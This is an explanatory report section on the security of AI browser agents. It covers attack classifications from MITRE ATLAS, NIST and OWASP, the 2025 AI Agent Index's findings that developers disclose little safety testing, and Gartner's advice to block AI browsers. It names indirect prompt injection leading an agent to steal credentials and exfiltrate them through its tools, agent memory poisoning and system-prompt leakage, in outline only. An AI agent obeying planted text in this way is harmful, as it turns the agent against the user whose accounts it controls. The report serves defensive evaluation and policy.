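MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Each technique has an identifier and belongs to a stage of an attack. A security team could record the Comet attack as an indirect prompt injection followed by credential theft and exfiltration through the agent's tools, so that another team could recognise the same sequence in a different product. In 2025 MITRE added techniques specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's memory.

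NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, last revised in March 2025, has the most systematic definitions. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. For generative models, it separates direct prompting, where the attacker is the person using the model, from indirect prompt injection. Vendors rely on much the same distinction, which is why Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker. But the distinction doesn't settle how to classify an attack where a user pastes in a stranger's prompt, because the user enters the text but didn't write it.

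These classifications can also include things that vendors reject as vulnerabilities. OWASP lists leakage of the system prompt as one of its ten risks. 0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla set up for flaws in language models, treats it as a breach of confidentiality and cites OWASP's entry and a MITRE technique. Microsoft says such a leak isn't a vulnerability. These positions differ less than they appear to, because OWASP also advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret. A leak matters mainly if the developer has put a password in the prompt or relied on it to control access.

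### What developers disclose about their agents

A company choosing a browser agent needs to know how the developer tested it, but developers publish little about this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information, up to the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as guardrails, sandboxing, internal test results and outside testing, and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases.

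For the five browser agents in the index, 24 of 40 entries (60 per cent) were empty, compared with 66 per cent for enterprise agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Bounty or disclosure programmes were more common, covering 18 agents. A developer may therefore invite outsiders to report flaws without publishing its own test results.

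Perplexity's Comet is one of the index's case studies. Staufer and colleagues found no agent-specific safety evaluation, no third-party testing and no sandboxing, although Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection. They placed Comet at the highest levels of autonomy in the index because, after the user gives it a task, it carries on without asking.

The index measures disclosure, so an empty entry doesn't mean that the developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments, so some mistakes may remain. The entries cover the agents and exclude the underlying models. That makes sense because an agent's tools and memory affect its safety, but it means a developer gets little credit for a thorough report on its model. OpenAI has opened its safety bounty and withdrawn Atlas since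 the cut-off date, so the index doesn't reflect either change.

The gaps still make it hard for buyers to compare products. Publishing an attack success rate exposes a vendor to criticism that vendors who publish nothing avoid. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting may not be enough and that governments may need to set structured requirements.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

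In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* (December 2025), Gartner, a research company that advises businesses, told security chiefs to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its analysts were concerned that the default settings put convenience ahead of security, that the browsers send page content and browsing data to the vendor's servers, and that planted text could make an agent act against the user. They also warned that employees might have an agent complete their compulsory security training.

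The Washington researchers reached a similar conclusion a few months later from their own tests. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public". A company also has more to lose than most individuals, because one employee's browser may give access to customer records, source code and the payroll system.

The strongest practical objection to banning AI browsers is that they are no longer a clear category. In late 2025 a company could block Atlas and Comet and keep Chrome, but Chrome and Edge now have their own agents, and ChatGPT and Claude are available as extensions. A ban on all browsers with AI features would cover the ones most employees already use, so administrators have to control individual features and extensions instead.

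A complete ban also covers features that pose much less risk than an agent in a logged-in session, such as Firefox's summariser, which couldn't take actions in the Washington tests. Some employees might respond by using an agent on a personal device, where the company can't control it. And investigators have confirmed few if any victims of planted text in browsers, so a company can't easily weigh the expected losses against the time an agent might save.

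Gartner's advice remains sensible for agents that act in accounts with sensitive data. For other uses, a company could probably allow summaries of public pages, let agents browse only while logged out, and require the vendor's test results before permitting anything more.
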